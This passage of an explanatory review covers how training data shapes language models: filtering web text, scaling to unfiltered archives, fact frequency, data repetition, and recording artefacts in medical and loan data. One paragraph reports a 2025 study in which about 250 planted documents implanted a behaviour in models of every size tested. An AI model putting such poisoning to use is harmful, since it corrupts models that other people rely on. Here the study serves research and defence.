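Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of this separation. It replaces the language model with a matrix of limited rank, where the rank $r$ is the number of independent patterns the matrix can store. The data come from several tasks whose inputs never overlap, so a model could in principle recognise which task each input belongs to. With unlimited data, the lowest possible error is

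$$\text{error} = \sum_{j>r}\sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}$$

where $\sigma_1^2, \sigma_2^2, \ldots$ measure the importance of the patterns, from largest to smallest. A pattern is more important if it is common in the data or has a large effect on the output. The matrix stores the first $r$ patterns, and those it has no room for add to the error.

Suppose a data set is 90% junk and 10% useful text, and each part contains one pattern. The two patterns are equally strong and have unrelated outputs, so their importances are 0.9 and 0.1. A matrix of rank 1 stores only the junk pattern. If a filter removes the junk, the matrix stores the useful pattern instead. A matrix of rank 2 stores both patterns without filtering, so the junk does no harm.

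This fits the finding that filtering helps small models most, but it does not prove that large language models store junk separately, because real inputs overlap and data are limited. The mathematical model also predicts only that junk becomes harmless. To explain why unfiltered text produces a better model, we must also assume that filters discard useful pages along with the junk, or that poor text reduces memorisation.

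### Does the result extend to the whole archive?

The full pool holds 240 trillion tokens, 24,000 times as many as the largest pool in the experiments. Mohri and colleagues estimated how much computing it would take for training on the full pool to overtake training on only the text that passes RefinedWeb's rules. For each model size, they used the measured crossing points to find a matching pool size and amount of training. They did this twice, with training fixed at 600 tokens per parameter and then at four epochs. Each set of points fit a straight line well on a logarithmic scale, and both lines gave an estimate near $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. The largest training run they cite used about $5 \times 10^{26}$, or 2,000 times less. They also cite a forecast of $10^{29}$ by 2030.

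The agreement between the two lines is weaker evidence than it seems. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one can work out which model each line implies at $10^{30}$ operations:

| Assumption | Parameters | Epochs over 240 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 tokens per parameter | 17 trillion | 42 |
| Four epochs | 170 trillion | 4 |

The two lines agree on the total computing but imply model sizes that differ tenfold. Both were fitted to the same crossing points, some of which the researchers had to extrapolate from unfinished loss curves. Each line has only one point per model size, so a close fit is not surprising. When the lines are extended this far, an error of 0.2 in the fitted exponent would change the answer about eightfold.

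The experiments are stronger evidence for the direction of the trend than for the figure of $10^{30}$. They also compare the raw archive only with text selected by existing filters, so a better filter could move the crossing point or remove it.

### False statements, duplicates and post-training

A large model can ignore random strings because they look different from normal text, but it cannot ignore a false sentence that looks exactly like a true one, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia."

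Mohri and colleagues derive when a filter would help in such a case. Let $p$ be the share of relevant text that gives the right answer, $a$ the fraction of that text that passes the filter, and $b$ the fraction of the wrong text that passes. Filtering then reduces the loss on the right answer by

$$-\ln\!\left(p + (1-p)\,\frac{b}{a}\right)$$

Filtering lowers the loss only if it removes a larger share of the wrong text than of the right text. If half the text is wrong and the filter removes half of the wrong text and none of the right, the loss falls by 0.29. If only 8% of the text is wrong, the same filter lowers the loss by 0.04. A filter that keeps 2% of the right text and 3% of the wrong text would make the model worse.

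To estimate how common false text is, the researchers searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and had a language model compare them with the answers. In medical genetics, an average of 2.8 pages supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The other three subjects had even lower shares of contradictions. But the search covered only subjects with rare, easily searchable keywords. Topics that attract propaganda or sales pitches could have a much higher share of false pages.

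The full archive also contains far more duplicates than a small random pool, and removing them does not always improve the model. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across 96 crawls at once, they lost up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. In a crawl from 2013, the text they kept had more advertisements and lists of keywords than the text they removed, and training on it produced a worse model. Pages that reappear in later crawls may be better on average than pages that don't. Nobody has tested how these effects would combine in a long training run on the whole unfiltered archive.

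The no-filter experiments also stopped before post-training, where filtering may still help. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, compared versions of its post-training data. Strict filtering removed 45% of the examples and raised the average of six benchmarks from 67.8 to 68.8. On one mathematics test, however, the model trained on strictly filtered data scored about two points lower than one trained on more loosely filtered data.

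### When each side is right

Filtering is the better choice when a developer has much more text than it can train the model on. This was true of the 2024 experiments and still is of most small models. With more computing power, a strict filter leaves too little text, so the model has to train on the same text repeatedly, with diminishing returns. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated that the best filter keeps the top 3% of their pool at $10^{20}$ operations and the top 30% at $10^{23}$. The 30% figure is an extrapolation, and Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend in their smaller experiments.

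The largest training run that Mohri and colleagues cite, at $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, falls between the two extremes. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, that budget would train a model with 2 trillion parameters on about 41 trillion tokens. This is about 11 epochs of DCLM-Baseline, which has 3.8 trillion tokens, but fewer than two epochs of the 24 trillion tokens that pass RefinedWeb's rules. A developer with that budget has good reason to loosen the quality classifier but little reason yet to train on the raw archive.

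The right filter depends on the target population as well as the budget. A strict filter suits a small model that will mainly answer academic questions in English, and removing abusive pages may be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy. But if a model has to understand everyday writing from many kinds of people, a strict filter discards relevant examples. More than 70% of the tokens in the unfiltered pool would have failed an English filter, yet training on the pool gave better results on tests that were mostly in English. Mohri and colleagues did not test other languages, where that text would probably help more.

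## How often must something appear in the data before a model learns it?

How often something must appear depends on the size of the model, the rest of the data, and whether the model has to recall a fact or work something out from it. Ordinary text mentions some things far more often than others. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted country names in the training data of OLMo-2, a family of open language models. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million.

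The number of times different items appear in text roughly follows Zipf's law, in which the item ranked $r$ occurs about $1/r$ times as often as the most common one. If the most common name has a million mentions, the hundredth most common has about 10,000. A developer who trains on a random 1% of the text keeps only about 100 of those 10,000 mentions.

### Common names before correct answers

Chan and colleagues studied how models learn to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about three times as often as Brazil in the OLMo-2 data, but Brazil is about 15 times as large. A model that picks the more common name will get this question wrong.

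The researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens, a mix of natural text and practice sentences that compared two countries by area. At regular points in training, they fitted a formula to predict which country the model would choose:

$$P(\text{first country}) = \sigma\!\left(a\ln\frac{c_1}{c_2} + b + d\ln\frac{v_1}{v_2}\right)$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the numbers of times each name has appeared in the training data so far, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the true areas, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The term with $a$ represents a preference for common names, $b$ represents a preference for the first or last country in the question, and the term with $d$ represents the correct comparison. To find out how much a model relied on each of these, the researchers removed its term and measured how much worse the formula predicted the model's choices.

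Every model began by choosing the more common name. What it did next depended on the share of practice sentences:

| Share of practice sentences | What the model's answers followed, in order |
| --- | --- |
| 0% or 0.01% | Frequency, position |
| 0.1% | Frequency, position, area |
| 1% | Frequency, area |

Frequency probably comes first because it is the easiest of the three patterns to learn. It also gives fairly good guesses, since larger countries tend to get more mentions.

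To test whether the uneven counts cause this early preference, the researchers selected natural text in which all the countries appeared about equally often. The preference became much weaker. When they also balanced the practice sentences, the preference nearly disappeared, and the models learned the correct comparison soonest. Selecting different documents also changes their topics, which may have contributed to the result.

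The models needed between 110,000 and 1.1 million tokens of practice sentences, but those sentences were worded exactly like the test questions, so they helped more directly than natural text does. The OLMo-2 models had no practice sentences. Those with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare countries by area, while the 13-billion-parameter model learned after about 1 trillion tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. Larger models therefore seem to need fewer examples.

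Earlier research found a similar disadvantage for rare facts. Chan and colleagues cite 2023 studies by Kandpal and colleagues and by Mallen and colleagues, in which the popularity of a person or thing strongly predicted whether a model answered questions about it correctly. Udandarao and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in models that connect images with text, accuracy on a visual concept rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in training examples of it. At that rate, going from 100 examples to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 100,000 to a million.

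### Planting facts in the training data

When a model answers questions about famous things more accurately than questions about obscure ones, frequency in the training data may not be the only cause. Writers may also explain famous things more clearly, or the test questions about them may be easier. Researchers can isolate the effect of frequency by adding invented facts to the training data, because the model cannot have learned those facts anywhere else and the researchers control how often each one appears.

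Testing how training data affects a model usually requires training a new model from scratch for each question, which is expensive. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) instead ran ten experiments in a single training run. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, changing 1.8% of the tokens, and compared it with an existing OLMo-2 model that had the same design but was trained without the changes. The run reproduced the results of five earlier studies, and a separate test found that the experiments had negligible effects on one another.

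In one experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk added texts about fictional people and things to a model's training data. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the invented facts and used the result to adjust how many of the texts it added to the data that followed. By the end, the texts made up about 0.01% of the training data, or 26 million tokens, and the model answered 25% of the questions about them correctly.

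The number of insertions needed depends partly on when they occur, because models forget. In another of the ten experiments, the model predicted a batch of text much better immediately after training on it, then lost a large part of that improvement as training continued.

A small share of the data can also teach a skill. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of the training text with school mathematics problems. The model became much better at such problems than the comparison model, and solved some that required more steps than any in its training data.

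### Changing the mixture

Developers can make a subject more frequent by giving its source a larger share of the data mixture. If the total number of tokens stays fixed, the other sources together have to contribute fewer.

Replacing some English training text with computer code can do little harm at first. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens, replacing varying amounts of the English text with Python code. Average scores on 19 language tasks did not fall until code made up more than half of the data. On two of the tasks, scores jumped as soon as the data included any code. The researchers suggest that code may teach a model to keep track of things over long passages.

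Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, compared 92 existing open models and found that training data with 15% to 25% code best balanced performance on language and programming tasks. They also found that models trained on a larger share of web text tended to score lower on truthfulness. These are only associations, since the models differed in many other ways. Few developers had released their full training data, so the researchers estimated its contents partly from text the models generated. Muennighoff and colleagues isolated the effect of code but tested only language tasks, so their 50% figure is the most code that could be included without harming those tasks, not an estimate of the best share.

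Raising a small source's share of the training data means repeating it. If a source with $U$ unique tokens makes up a share $h$ of a mixture of $D$ tokens, the model trains on that source $hD/U$ times. For example, if German makes up 10% of a 10-billion-token run but there are only 50 million unique tokens of it, the German text appears 20 times.

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) studied this case in more than 2,000 training runs. A model could often train on a scarce source 15 to 20 times before its predictions for that source got worse. With 50 million German tokens and plenty of English, the best share of German was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for one with 539 million parameters. The models trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so both shares amount to roughly 20 passes over the German text.

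Adding slightly worse text can be better than repeating the best text. Sedova and colleagues compared training on the 1% of web documents that a quality classifier rated highest with training on a selection from the top 10%. After 30 billion tokens, the loss on the classifier's own reference texts was 2.80 with the narrow selection and 2.33 with the broader one.

### Why small test runs mislead

Developers usually choose a mixture by trying several on short training runs. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, showed why the choice can be wrong for a longer run. They mixed FineWeb, which is ordinary web text, with WikiText, a collection of good Wikipedia articles containing 117 million tokens. The number of passes over WikiText depends on the length of the run:

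| Share of WikiText | Short run, 0.23 billion tokens | Full run, 3.74 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2 passes | 32 passes |
| 15% | 0.3 passes | 4.8 passes |

For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the short run gave an estimate of 100% for the best share of WikiText, but the best share in the full run was 15%. Two passes over WikiText's good articles did no harm in the short run. Using only WikiText in the full run would have meant 32 passes, enough to do harm.

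Zhou and colleagues corrected this by shrinking WikiText along with the run. With one-sixteenth of the articles and one-sixteenth of the training, each mixture repeats the articles as many times as in the full run. The error fell from 85 points to 10. Extrapolating from two ordinary test runs of different lengths was about as accurate, but those runs used 19% of the full run's tokens instead of 6%.

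The correction failed for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. That model did best with about 24 passes over WikiText, and the reduced set left it too little distinct text to learn from. The experiments also measured how well the model predicted the scarce source under each mixture, not its general ability.

### What repeated text is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues estimated the value of repeating an entire data set. They assumed that each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. If each pass keeps a fraction $1-\delta$ of the previous pass's value, then $U$ unique tokens and $R$ repeats are worth

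$$U\left[1 + (1-\delta) + (1-\delta)^2 + \dots + (1-\delta)^R\right]$$

fresh tokens. Writing $R^*$ for $(1-\delta)/\delta$ and treating $\delta$ as small turns this sum into a formula for the effective amount of data:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

The first pass does not count as a repeat, so $R$ is the number of epochs minus one. $D'$ then replaces the number of training tokens in the standard scaling law. Fitting the formula to 182 training runs gave $R^* = 15.4$. With 100 billion unique tokens, the results are:

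| Passes | Tokens read | Effective tokens | Average value of a repeated token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | – |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 0.91 |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion | 0.36 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.64 trillion | Approaches 0 |

Training a model for four passes, or epochs, over the same text is almost as good as training it once on four times as much text. The fortieth pass takes as much computing as the first but adds only about 8% as much effective data. In one test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. Many developers adopted four epochs as a rule of thumb.

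### When more passes make the model worse

In the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, extra passes over the same data can stop helping a model but can't make it worse. In practice, a model can overfit, learning the peculiarities of its training text and becoming worse at predicting new text. The researchers saw this in some runs and excluded those they identified as overfitting when they fitted the formula.

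Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for overfitting to the standard law. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

where $D$ includes repeated tokens and $P$ measures how quickly the model overfits. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. Even this version fitted the data of Muennighoff and colleagues better than their own formula did.

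The two approaches give different advice on how to spend a computing budget. Lovelace and colleagues trained the model that each formula recommended for 500 million unique tokens and $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, using a more detailed version of their own law. They compared the models by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is lower for better models:

| Scaling law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
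| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard law | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Overfitting also depends on the training method. Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, which makes it harder for a model to memorise details. Raising weight decay to ten times the usual strength reduced the overfitting coefficient $P$ by about 70%.

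Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model can become with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computing. With ordinary settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. After the researchers tuned the weight decay, which for the largest models meant raising it to about 30 times the usual value, the loss fell steadily as models grew. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped even more. Three 300-million-parameter models combined this way had a lower loss than the researchers' estimate for a single, infinitely large model.

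The best number of passes through the training data varies. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of different sizes on the same 1 billion unique tokens. Loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of unique web text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed close to 4 at every size. Their runs used no weight decay, so a better-regularised model might tolerate more passes.

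*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) supports a narrower version of the four-epoch rule. Based on a fitted law, it recommends four passes only for models with about 3 billion parameters and roughly 20 unique tokens per parameter, and fewer passes for larger models or larger amounts of data. This recommendation is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 600 million parameters.

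Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens become more valuable when a model has more tokens per parameter, while Qin and colleagues found that they become less valuable. Chai and Xiong measured the value by comparing repeated runs directly with runs on fresh text. Qin and colleagues inferred it from a fitted law, where a small error in predicted loss can cause a large error in the estimated value of a token. This favours the direct measurements, but the studies also used different data and training settings, and nobody has settled the question for large models.

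The order in which data is repeated also matters. When Chai and Xiong repeated each part of the data several times in a row, instead of going through the whole set each time, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Repetition also raised the loss sooner on code than on books. After 16 passes, the loss of a small model trained on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss of one trained on books had not risen.

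### How much human text is left

Repetition is becoming more important because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold, while web text grows by 3%. A developer who keeps text and parameters in the usual proportion needs about twice as much text whenever computing power quadruples.

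In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for differences in quality and for some repetition. They expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. The largest training run that Mohri and colleagues cite would need about 41 trillion tokens by the usual rule of thumb. If that amount doubled every year, it would pass 300 trillion in three years.

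The date when text will run out is uncertain because developers can change how much text they use per parameter, loosen their filters or add AI-written text. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier forecast by Villalobos and colleagues that high-quality English text would run out by 2024.

Many languages are already short of training text. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that filtering one web collection leaves on the order of 100 million tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 5 million parameters in a single pass.

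### When the number of copies matters

Repeating a few documents many times can harm a model more than training on the whole data set twice. In an experiment by Hernandez and colleagues, cited by Muennighoff and colleagues, repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse. Repetition also makes a model more likely to memorise the repeated text.

Bordt and Pawelczyk measured this by adding questions from standard benchmarks, along with their answers, to the training data. Four copies of each question raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. Four copies had little effect partly because the model forgot much of what it had learned from them.

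They also inserted strings of rare tokens and tested how easily someone could tell from the trained model that the strings had been in its training data. Increasing the number of copies from 1 to 16 doubled the measured privacy risk. Removing exact duplicates reduces memorisation but does not rule out verbatim output. In another of the ten experiments, the model completed 74.4% of a set of test sequences word for word, although none had appeared in the training data in exactly that form.

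In some cases, the number of examples matters more than their share of the data. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that about 250 planted documents could implant a behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models needed no more of these documents than the smallest, although the largest were trained on far more ordinary text.

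This is probably because a model learns conditional frequencies. If 250 documents mention an invented town, everything the model learns about that town comes from them, whether the rest of the data contains 10 billion tokens or 100 billion. A false claim about the capital of Australia, however, would have to compete with all the true ones. The 2025 experiment tested a simple behaviour. A more complex behaviour, or one that conflicts with the rest of the data, might require many more documents.

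## When does a model learn how records were made instead of what they describe?

Hospitals, banks and police forces keep records for their own work. A hospital file contains the tests a doctor chose to order, a loan book covers the applicants a bank chose to lend to, and a police log depends partly on where officers patrolled. A model trained on such records learns patterns in these decisions as well as in the illnesses, debts and crimes, and sometimes the decisions predict the outcome better than the recorded facts do.

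*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined the records of all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated in one year. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with a patient's odds of being alive three years later, after adjustment for age, sex and race. This analysis ignored the test results. Patients with an order were more likely to die for 211 of those tests and less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests from routine check-ups.

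They then compared each test's result with its timing: the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind. Either the result or the timing improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them. White blood cell counts show how large the effect can be:

| White blood cell count | Alive three years later |
| --- | --- |
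| Normal, ordered at 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low, ordered at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high, ordered at 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal, less than a day after the last test | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low, at least a year after the last test | 97.4% |
| Abnormally high, at least a year after the last test | 95.3% |

Doctors rarely order a blood test at 4 am unless they think the patient is ill. The hour of the test does not affect the patient's health, but it is evidence of the doctor's judgement, which may not be recorded anywhere else in the file.

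Much of timing's advantage came from the interval between tests. When the models used only one test per patient, the hour or weekday was the best single predictor for 118 of 248 tests, and the result or its "abnormal" flag was the best for 126. The models were also deliberately simple, and timing might be less important in a realistic model, which would include diagnoses and drugs.

### Why values are missing

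A blank in a medical file can be informative for the same reason. *Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks with Clinically Informative Outcomes* (2026) gives the example of HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. Doctors are more likely to order it when they suspect diabetes, so whether the value is missing depends on the value itself. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have diabetes, and doctors test 80 of them and 90 of the other 900. Then 47% of the tested patients have diabetes, compared with 10% of all patients. An analyst who fills the blanks with typical tested values will make the whole group look much sicker than it is.

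Keeping only patients with plenty of data does not avoid the problem, because it selects sick people. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients in the fourth class of a standard physical health scale had laboratory results on five times as many days as those in the first and healthiest class.

### Treatment that hides a risk

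*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each patient characteristic. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

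Another of the models consisted of readable rules, and one rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than those without asthma.

```
asthma → more dangerous pneumonia  → death more likely
asthma → faster, more intense care → death less likely
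```

A model that sees only asthma and death learns the sum of the two paths. Suppose that 20% of patients with asthma and 10% of the others would die if they stayed at home, and that intensive care removes three-quarters of the risk. If every patient with asthma gets intensive care and nobody else does, the recorded death rates are 5% and 10%. In general, for a patient with characteristics $x$ and possible treatments $t$, the model learns

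$$p(\text{death} \mid x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\; p(\text{death} \mid x, t)$$

but a doctor who is deciding whether to send the patient home needs $p(\text{death} \mid x, \text{home})$. In the example, no patient with asthma stayed at home, so the records contain no information about the 20% however many patients they cover.

The researchers chose logistic regression for the planned clinical trial, even though it was less accurate than the neural networks. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but the researchers could see and change that weight. The neural networks had surely learned the same thing, and nobody could tell which other dangerous patterns they had learned.

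Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of the pneumonia cases with a method that gives each characteristic a separate curve, which a doctor can inspect and redraw. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so making the model readable did not reduce its performance here. Asthma again seemed to lower the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, perhaps because those patients had also received earlier or more intensive care.

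Some curves reflected how staff kept records. The files used zero for any value that staff had not measured or had assumed to be normal, and the heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients. For blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, a zero lowered the predicted risk, which suggests that doctors seldom order the test for patients who look healthy. Redrawing a curve corrects such a pattern only if an expert notices it and knows roughly what the true curve should be.

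### Outcomes that exist only for some cases

A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

```
officer's judgement → approval → repayment or default on record
officer's judgement → refusal  → no outcome on record
```

Suppose 1,000 people with irregular incomes apply for business loans. The application form records their income, but the loan officers also meet them and judge their plans.

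| Officer's view of the plan | Applicants | Would default | Decision | Defaults on record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing | 200 | 20 (10%) | Approve | 20 |
| Unconvincing | 800 | 320 (40%) | Refuse | None |

In the loan book, 10% of borrowers with irregular incomes default, but 34% would if the bank approved every such applicant. If the bank also approves everyone with a salary, and 15% of them default, a model trained on the loan book will rate people with irregular incomes as safer than people with salaries. Held-out loans will show the same pattern, because officers selected those borrowers in the same way. The error will appear only when the bank replaces the officers with the model and starts lending to people the officers would have refused.

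*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same gap in bail decisions, where a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that person. The paper also cites research showing that testing a credit model only on approved applicants gives systematically wrong estimates of its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

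Training only on accepted cases can push a model's parameters to extreme values. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small theoretical example in which every accepted case has the same outcome. The loss on those cases keeps falling as the model's single parameter grows, so training sets the parameter to the highest value allowed, regardless of what would have happened in the rejected cases.

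### A convenient measure in place of the target

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs. To choose the patients, they used a commercial algorithm that predicted each person's future health care costs. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients who scored in the 97th percentile or above qualified automatically, and those from the 55th to the 96th were flagged for a doctor to consider.

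Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they had 26% more chronic illnesses. The reason is that illness is only one cause of spending:

```
illness        → care received → cost
access to care → care received → cost
```

Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them at the same level of illness. If costs rise in proportion to the number of illnesses, a 26% gap in illnesses at equal cost means spending per illness was about 21% lower for Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

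The algorithm could predict costs perfectly and still have this fault. A held-out test would not reveal it, because the held-out cases are also labeled with cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the algorithm's scores with separate evidence of illness.

Developers can correct the fault by training on a more direct measure, but the alternatives often come from the same records. Agniel and colleagues point out that the date of a diabetes code is the date of the diagnosis, not the start of the disease, and that the code may depend on what insurers will pay for. They cite a study in which paying medical practices to screen for depression greatly increased new diagnoses. Counting diagnoses instead of dollars would therefore still understate illness among people who seldom see a doctor.

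### Chest X-rays that identify the hospital

Images also contain traces of how people made them, such as the type of scanner or the metal marker that shows which side is left. A model can use these as a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the target population.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the networks on new patients from the same sources and on patients from Indiana.

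| Training images | AUC on new patients, same source | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Most of the jump to 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart rather than from having more data. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from both.

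The counts of images show how much that knowledge is worth. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the images with pneumonia, while NIH supplied 79.9% of those without. Suppose a "model" ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and ignores the lungs. It ranks a random pair correctly if the image with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and half the time if both are from the same hospital:

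$$0.915 \times 0.799 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.915 \times 0.201 + 0.085 \times 0.799) \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for this rule on their test images. When they tested the combined model on each hospital separately, where the rule is useless, the model's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

To check the explanation, they drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only where the pneumonia cases came from. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the model did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the training hospitals. When it was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model did better on new patients from those hospitals but not on patients in Indiana.

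The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore overstates how much worse the model became at reading X-rays, because the shortcut had raised the higher score. The combined model scored best of the three in Indiana, but that comparison is uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

### Newer medical models

Developers of medical imaging systems now often start from a foundation model pretrained on a large collection of images. Many of these models still identify the source of an image easily. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models for microscope images of tissue and found that all strongly encoded the medical centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that a classifier could predict the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy for nine of the ten. The models' mistakes in telling cancer types apart were linked to similar-looking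 images from the same centre.

Being able to identify the source of a record does not by itself make a model fail on data from other sources. In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) used eight methods, including four foundation models, to turn brain scans from 17 public data sets into lists of numbers. With any of the methods, a simple classifier could identify the data set from these lists with a balanced accuracy of at least 84%, compared with 6% for guessing. The classifier reached 94% even with lists from a network with random parameters, so the scans themselves differ enough to identify their data set.

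Luu and Tuchinov then trained classifiers to recognise the MRI sequence, a choice of scanner settings that determines which tissues look bright. Within a data set, balanced accuracy was 84% to 97%. On an unseen data set, it fell to between 44% and 55% for six of the methods. The other two, 3DINO and SAM-Med3D, are foundation models pretrained on scans of many organs, and they reached 72% and 69%. 3DINO was the best both at identifying the source and on unseen data, which suggests that identifying the source did not cause the drop in accuracy.

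The failure came from how the lists of numbers represented the scans. For example, if switching from one sequence to another raises the first number in the lists from data set A but the second number in those from data set B, a classifier trained on A will use the wrong number in B. Luu and Tuchinov measured how well the directions of these changes agreed between data sets and found that greater agreement went with better accuracy on unseen data, with a rank correlation of 0.60. Most of the evidence comes from one easy task and simple classifiers, and retraining the whole model might give different results.

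General-purpose models that read both images and text can also get answers right without much use of the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) put 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to several open-weight models, which anyone can download. They then kept the question and swapped in another patient's X-ray. A correct answer should have changed if the finding in question, such as fluid around the lungs, was present in one X-ray and absent in the other, and stayed the same otherwise.

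| Model | Accuracy on original X-rays | Correct answers changed, opposite finding | Correct answers changed, same finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 15.0% | 13.6% |

LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. A text-only model that never received an X-ray scored 55.3%, higher than two of the models in the table. On 452 questions from a collection in which the finding is always present, the text-only model scored 91.8% and beat every multimodal model that used the image. A model can score well on those questions by expecting a yes, because of how people assembled the collection.

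The three best models did use the X-rays, though they kept about half of their correct answers when the right answer had reversed. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The study did not include the largest commercial models, which may do better.

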